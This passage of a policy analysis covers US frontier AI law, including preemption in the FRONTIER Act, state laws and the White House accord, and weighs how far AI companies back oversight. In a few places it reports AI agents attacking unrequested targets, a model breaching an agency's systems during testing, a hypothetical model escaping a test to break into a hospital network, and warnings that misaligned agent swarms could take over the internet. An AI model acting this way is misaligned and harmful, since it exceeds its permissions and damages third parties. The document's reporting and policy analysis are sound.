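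| Trahan's outline (November 2026) | Rules less protective than the federal ones | No limit reported | Same, plus wider incident reporting and audits of AI that helps to build AI |

### The wording of section 9

Section 9(b) of the bill, as posted on Trahan's website, forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, since the law took effect before the bill existed. But the July summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the clause is aimed at, so the sponsors plainly meant it to cover SB 53.

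The clause preempting state rules on incident reports covers safety incidents involving any "AI model", but the federal duty to report covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a smaller model escaped a test and broke into a hospital's network, its developer would have no federal duty to report the incident, and no state could require a report. The preemption of audit and transparency rules is probably narrower because it depends on "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines in terms of frontier models.

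Section 9 also has no provision restoring states' powers if a court struck down the federal duties. Congress could add one with a single sentence.

States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and to sue over violations of the federal duties, but their suits would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

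Trahan's floor would remove most of these problems, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". California's SB 53 has a broader rule against false statements than the FRONTIER Act but a narrower definition of an incident. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, California would keep its rule on false statements and lose its rule on incidents. If they compared whole laws, it would keep both or lose both. A definition in the bill could settle this, but Trahan has not yet released new text.

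### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance a revised bill without Obernolte. Democratic votes alone could pass it in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 31 more votes than Democrats have in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

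Republican leaders have mostly wanted an AI bill to limit state laws. By switching to a floor, Trahan gives up her main bargaining chip with the Republicans whose votes she would need. She might win some of their votes anyway, since a few Republicans now support slowing AI development, but a compromise between a floor and a ceiling seems more likely to become law.

Lawmakers have reached no agreement so far in December. On 4 December, AP reported that they remained divided over preemption and over whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. On 1 December, Fiefia, EPIC's director Alan Butler and Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, had debated preemption in Washington. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Butler did not expect a law within a year and that Fiefia was not confident of a comprehensive one.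 Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. The longer Congress waits, the more state laws a federal ceiling would have to displace.

### The case for one national rule

Schruers argues that differing state definitions and duties make it costly to operate nationwide, especially for small businesses. He also says some rules conflict, such as online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

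These costs are real, but they matter less for frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall on a few very large companies. The rules also mostly overlap rather than conflict. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline.

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because businesses would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Most of the savings therefore depend on how much state laws would actually slow adoption.

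Even if the figure were right, it would be of little use to Congress in assessing the FRONTIER Act. It concerns state AI laws in general, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The laws most likely to make a hospital or a bank hesitate over AI regulate its use, and section 9 leaves those in place.

Expertise and national security are better reasons for a national rule. Someone testing whether a model can design a pathogen may need classified information, which federal agencies have and state offices mostly lack. Rep. Erin Houchin, who co-sponsored the June draft, warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put America behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That overstates the present problem, since only three states have frontier laws, and those laws are similar.

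Some defenders of state power accept part of this argument. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and would keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption in areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but only once a strong federal law is in place. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether states should give up their powers before they know how good the federal law will be.

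### The case for state rules

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier laws while Congress has enacted none, and legislators can correct a state law fairly quickly. California's incident definition missed the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, and the legislature could widen it in 2027. Section 9(b) would prevent that, and California would have to wait for Congress to correct any similar mistake in the federal law. Fiefia objected to the June draft because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and section 9(b) has no end date.

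States can also test different rules. Illinois, unlike California, requires yearly outside audits, so from 2028 Congress will be able to see what those audits find and what they cost.

State laws also protect against a federal law that is weak or unenforced. The Commerce Department would administer the FRONTIER Act under a president who has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. If the department licensed lenient assessors, state attorneys general could still sue over the federal duties, but no state could write a stricter rule if federal law set a ceiling.

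OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt the common core of the state laws and then displace them. This would preserve some of what the states have learned, but how much depends on which duties count as the core. If only the duties in all three laws count, the developer would lose its strictest obligation, Illinois's audits. Butler would instead have Congress find the strongest protection in any state and match it nationally, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts. Either approach would give companies a fairly uniform standard, but the two standards would differ greatly in strictness.

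### One developer in California, Illinois and the EU

Suppose a large developer sells its models in all three places in early 2028, when Illinois's audits have begun. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and Congress has still not passed a federal law.

| | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (Code of Practice) | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Required, and subject to audit | Sent to the AI Office | Most of the text |
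| Model report | Summary of risk assessments | Similar to California's | Must also justify the remaining risk | Test results, but not the justification |
| Outside check | None under SB 53 | Yearly audit of the company | Independent evaluation of the model | Some evidence |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The facts, but not the filing |

The developer could write one framework and adapt it. The European version would need extra material, because the Code covers some dangers that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, such as large-scale manipulation of people. The developer would also have to keep the versions consistent, because breaking a promise made in one could be a violation in more than one place.

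A developer could not reuse the outside checks as easily, because the Illinois audit examines the company and the European evaluation examines a model. The Illinois auditor could still use the European evaluators' report as evidence that the company ran the tests it promised.

Incidents would cause the most repetition. Suppose the company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March that thieves have copied a model's weights and that someone has been hurt as a result. If the theft meets each law's definition of an incident, it would owe these reports:

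- **By 9 a.m. on 9 March:** the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's Attorney General.
- **By 11 March:** the European AI Office, if it treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach.
- **By 21 March:** California's Office of Emergency Services.

Checking three definitions would be harder for the company's lawyers than writing three letters. State deadlines drop to 24 hours in an emergency, so the lawyers would have to do this within a day or so, while the company's engineers were still working out what the thieves had taken.

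A developer whose model fell between the European and American computation thresholds would have to give the AI Office a model report but could release the model in California without one.

Governments can reduce this repetition without preemption by accepting each other's documents. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. Similar provisions for other states' reports and a shared form would save companies much of the work, while leaving each state free to ask for more.

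A federal ceiling would replace the California and Illinois rules with a single federal set, but Congress cannot change the European rules. Under a federal floor, Illinois might keep its own audit alongside the federal one. The same auditor could probably do both in one visit, checking whether the company follows its own framework for the federal audit and whether that framework meets the Illinois statute for the state audit.

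## How far AI companies support oversight

AI companies lobby on nearly all of these rules, and most large companies now say they want some kind of oversight. That support may mean anything from no commitment at all to a willingness to let an official take their best product off the market.

### Six degrees of support

The list runs roughly from the cheapest kind of support to the most expensive.

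1. **Endorsing the principle.** A chief executive says that AI needs guardrails.
2. **Signing a voluntary pledge.** The company promises particular steps, which critics can check later, but it can stop at any time without a penalty.
3. **Proposing detailed rules.** The company publishes its own version of what a law should require, so readers can see which duties it left out.
4. **Backing a specific bill.** The company supports a text that somebody else wrote, including the parts it dislikes.
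5. **Accepting a rule that could stop its own release.**
6. **Spending money accordingly.** The company and its executives fund candidates who want the same rules.

Political spending is mostly useful as a check on the other five, since a company can praise a bill while its executives spend money to defeat the bill's author. Timing also matters, because a company that waits until after the vote to back a bill can no longer change the result and gives up almost nothing.

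A company's support for oversight can change. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, when Congress was not close to passing any such law. A year later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass it.

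### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom in a letter against a "patchwork of state rules". It asked him to imagine the Space Race if California's engineers had been hampered by state regulations on transistors.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI wanted more state laws. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, based on what models can do, before it adjourned. In the meantime, OpenAI would support the states. Lehane listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the independent audits in a Massachusetts bill as measures OpenAI had backed, and added four California bills on organisations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening by companies that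 make synthetic DNA.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only whether the governor signed them. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 is better evidence that it supports oversight, because that bill requires yearly outside audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, often a critic of the company, was pleasantly surprised by that endorsement, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

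One of Lehane's proposals would fill a gap that the Medicare breach exposed. A developer would have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security its model got around during development or testing, if the model materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Services Australia would have had a good claim to notice under this rule, though OpenAI could have disputed whether its model's actions met the "materially" threshold. The proposal also requires "prompt" notice without setting a deadline in days.

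The post is less definite on federal law. Lehane expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but did not name a bill. The post also called on governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. That goes further than OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which in June left the decision to release a model with its developer. Lehane did not explain who would enforce these standards against a company that disagreed.

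### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Three days after Lehane's post, the head of Anthropic made a more demanding proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation and because the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

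Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. Today's models do show them, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps short of halting training: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

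Anthropic committed on its own only to the embedded evaluators. Limits on pace would require the other companies to take part, and competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants government support for that step. The part of the plan that would burden Anthropic most therefore depends on other companies and the government.

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needs to "pace the frontier" and promised to host evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply endorsed the full plan. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss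 Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

The two governments whose help the plan needs turned it down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Together with Anthropic's June proposal that an agency should be able to block a dangerous release, this is the strongest position on oversight any large developer has taken. Amodei described Anthropic's own actions as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time, so it could still change them without breaking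 a rule.

### The White House accord

Trump had rebuked Amodei over the September essay, but both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the document is two pages long, and one of those pages is signatures.

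The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the four layers of control that each company is to set up:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
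2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The first three layers closely follow banks' three lines of defence, except that the third is an outside auditor rather than an internal one. The fourth corresponds to the board that receives the auditors' findings. A company that built all four properly would have a better route for warnings than OpenAI apparently had before the Hugging Face breach.

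The third layer checks whether controls work as the company intended. It is close to a compliance audit, so a company with modest goals for its controls could pass easily. The four clauses also contain no duty to publish anything, so the board would learn what the auditor found, but customers, regulators and the public might not.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Eastland reported that it carries no legal weight. The strength of the promise is also unclear, because the text recommends what companies "should" do but ends with a line stating that each is committed to doing it. Under the accord, the four layers could still be turned into law later.

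The signatories also did not agree on how to choose an auditor. The accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it also fails to define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow audit of them and issue a favourable report, and the company would still have met its commitment. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord's text does leave these points undefined.

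Most of the executives were enthusiastic. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei was more reserved, telling reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced innovation and regulation, but his colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. These reactions come from the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), which also reports that some of the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

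For two months little happened in public, apart from OpenAI presenting its contracts with evaluators as part of its work under the accord. On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its internal controls in place.
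- **By 31 January 2027**, each company has minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, and by January outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standards to work from for the first month, and the milestones include no date for a finished audit. The milestones also require little of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had hired outside evaluators by November, so they are a more informative test of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

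### Where each company stands

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of the EU's Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which addresses catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI originally opposed the law but later supported it, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, both companies welcomed it and also asked for a federal law.

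The FRONTIER Act is the most demanding of the broad federal bills, and no frontier developer was among its early public supporters. In July 2026, Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from nine organisations, including the Institute for Law & AI, Encode, AVERI and Fathom. All nine are research, policy or advocacy groups, and Fathom helped draft the bill. The list appeared less than a week after the bill did, so a company's absence could reflect opposition, caution or slow legal review. The absence would be more informative if the companies were still missing when Trahan publishes a revised text.

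The table lists each organisation's clearest step towards oversight and the strongest reason to discount that step. It draws on Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), which proposed licensing for the most capable models.

| Organisation | Clearest step towards oversight | Reason for caution | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed a law that could block its releases and limit its pace | Has acted alone mainly on evaluators | Amodei, November 2026 |
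| OpenAI | Backed state laws that require outside audits | Its blueprint leaves release decisions to developers | Lehane, September 2026 |
| Google | Signed the EU Code and the accord | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Infosecurity Magazine, on the accord of September 2026 |
| Meta | Signed the accord | Refused the EU Code in 2025 | The Western Journal, September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Proposed licensing; agreed to CAISI testing | Not among the accord's six signatories | *Governing AI*, May 2023; NIST, May 2026 |
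| xAI | Musk backed SB 1047 and a slower pace | Sued over Colorado's AI law | Financial Express, September 2026 |
| Nvidia | Signed the accord | Sells chips to the companies it would audit alongside | Duball, September 2026 |
| CCIA (trade group) | Expects some federal law | Wants it to replace differing state rules | Keith, December 2026 |

Trade groups make a company's position harder to judge, because the company can leave opposition to them. Google and Meta belong to CCIA, which made the $600 billion estimate in favour of preemption. In 2025 two other industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53. A group's position is at best an average of its members' views, so it is weak evidence about any one company. But a company that supports a law could ask its trade group to stay neutral, and few seem to have announced doing so.

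### Political money

The largest early fund was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back it personally. It campaigns against state AI rules and said it raised $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. The Next Web reported that it later pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor.

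Brockman also signed the White House accord for OpenAI. The money is his own, and OpenAI's policy staff have backed state bills, including Bores's. The Next Web suggests that both positions could be consistent if OpenAI cares about which state rules pass. It noted that the company had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions that would let the state suspend an AI company's operations. Still, a legislator wondering whether sponsoring an audit bill would bring trouble would probably pay more attention to the super PAC than to the blog post.

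Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, when it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helps lead the group. The sum is small beside Anthropic's revenue, but it came from the company itself.

Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025, including one for California's state elections, where the main frontier AI law was being written. Together with Leading the Future, they put far more declared money behind lighter state regulation than there is behind stricter rules. These figures are early and may not reflect the final split by election day. AI-funded groups also often run advertisements about subjects other than AI, which makes it hard to tell what voters were endorsing.

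### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

The accord is the third large voluntary pledge in just over three years, so there is a record to go on.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three co-authors scored 16 companies, the original seven and nine that joined later, on the eight White House commitments of 2023. Their detailed rubric gave credit only for conduct that a company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

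This method measures what companies disclose as well as what they do. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But a company can report that an outsider tested its defences without revealing what they are. The commitment was meant to reassure the public, and it does little to reassure them if nobody outside the company can check it.

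The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies had signed, and 12 had published a framework by late 2025. xAI published a draft on time and promised the final version within three months. It missed that deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out, and published the final version in August.

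*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

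The companies had promised to write frameworks, and the graders judged how good those frameworks were against standards that older industries took decades to develop, so a low mark does not mean a company broke its promise. Together, the two studies suggest that signatories do the parts of a pledge that are visible and have a deadline, though often late, and do less where the wording is open to interpretation. Based on that record, most of the accord's six signatories will probably name an auditor around the end of December, but it is much harder to predict what the auditors will be allowed to examine.

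### Why companies support oversight

Four explanations are common, and more than one can be true of the same company.

One explanation for the companies' support is that their leaders are worried about AI. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all warned about it for years, and Amodei worked on its risks before founding Anthropic. This explanation best fits the steps a company takes alone. For example, Anthropic hosts METR with no veto over its findings, which exposes it to embarrassment that its rivals avoid. Warnings alone are weaker evidence. Anthropic's share-offering prospectus also describes how autonomous models could do real-world harm, but companies list risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

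**Companies need the public's trust.** In a Quinnipiac poll that Eastland cites, taken shortly before the midterm elections, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. Lehane openly makes the commercial argument that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust the technology enough to adopt it. If this is the main reason companies support oversight, their support should rise after scandals and fade as news coverage does, and they should favour visible measures that cost little. The accord fits this pattern well. So does much of OpenAI's shift, which came within weeks of the Hugging Face and Medicare disclosures, although Lehane's explanation, a jump in capabilities, fits the same dates.

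AI companies may support oversight because they want a single federal rule. A company might accept duties it dislikes to avoid fifty different sets of state duties. If so, it should lose interest in a bill that keeps the duties but lets states add more. Trahan's plan to turn the FRONTIER Act's ceiling on state rules into a floor would test this directly. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315, a state law stricter than California's, is some evidence against this explanation, though Lehane plans for the states to converge on a standard that Congress then adopts.

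**They want an advantage over smaller rivals.** The Next Web argued that a rich laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so making it law would cost a large company little, while a smaller one might have to set up a new team to comply. Cost estimates partly support this. Koivula and Tlaie's lower estimate of what outside assessment might cost a leading company was $10 million a year. That is 0.015% of Anthropic's recent revenue of about $68 billion a year, but 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached SB 53's $500 million threshold.

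A start-up with revenue of $50 million would pay nothing, because the large-developer duties would not apply to it, and Lehane wants federal rules limited to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. The companies with the most to fear are those just above the threshold. A better test of the leaders' support for oversight is whether they would accept rules that hurt them more than the companies behind them. A limit on model capability would do that, because it would stop the company in front while the others caught up. A rule that slowed everyone by the same proportion would preserve the lead that Anthropic and OpenAI now have. Amodei's critics should therefore look at which kind of limit Anthropic supports once one is drafted.

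Alberto noted that some readers see the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's share offering. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful does advertise its power, but a promise to improve it more slowly would worry most investors unless they expected every competitor to be held back too. Anthropic could answer this criticism by delaying a profitable model while its rivals went ahead, and by publishing the reason.

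The most useful evidence of a company's support for oversight is private. Lobbyists send congressional staff marked-up drafts of bills, and a company that praises audits in public may use those drafts to ask for a narrower scope or a weaker penalty. Federal lobbying reports show which bills a company worked on and how much it spent, but not which side it took. If Congress required companies to disclose the changes they request to frontier AI bills, anyone could compare those requests with the companies' public statements.
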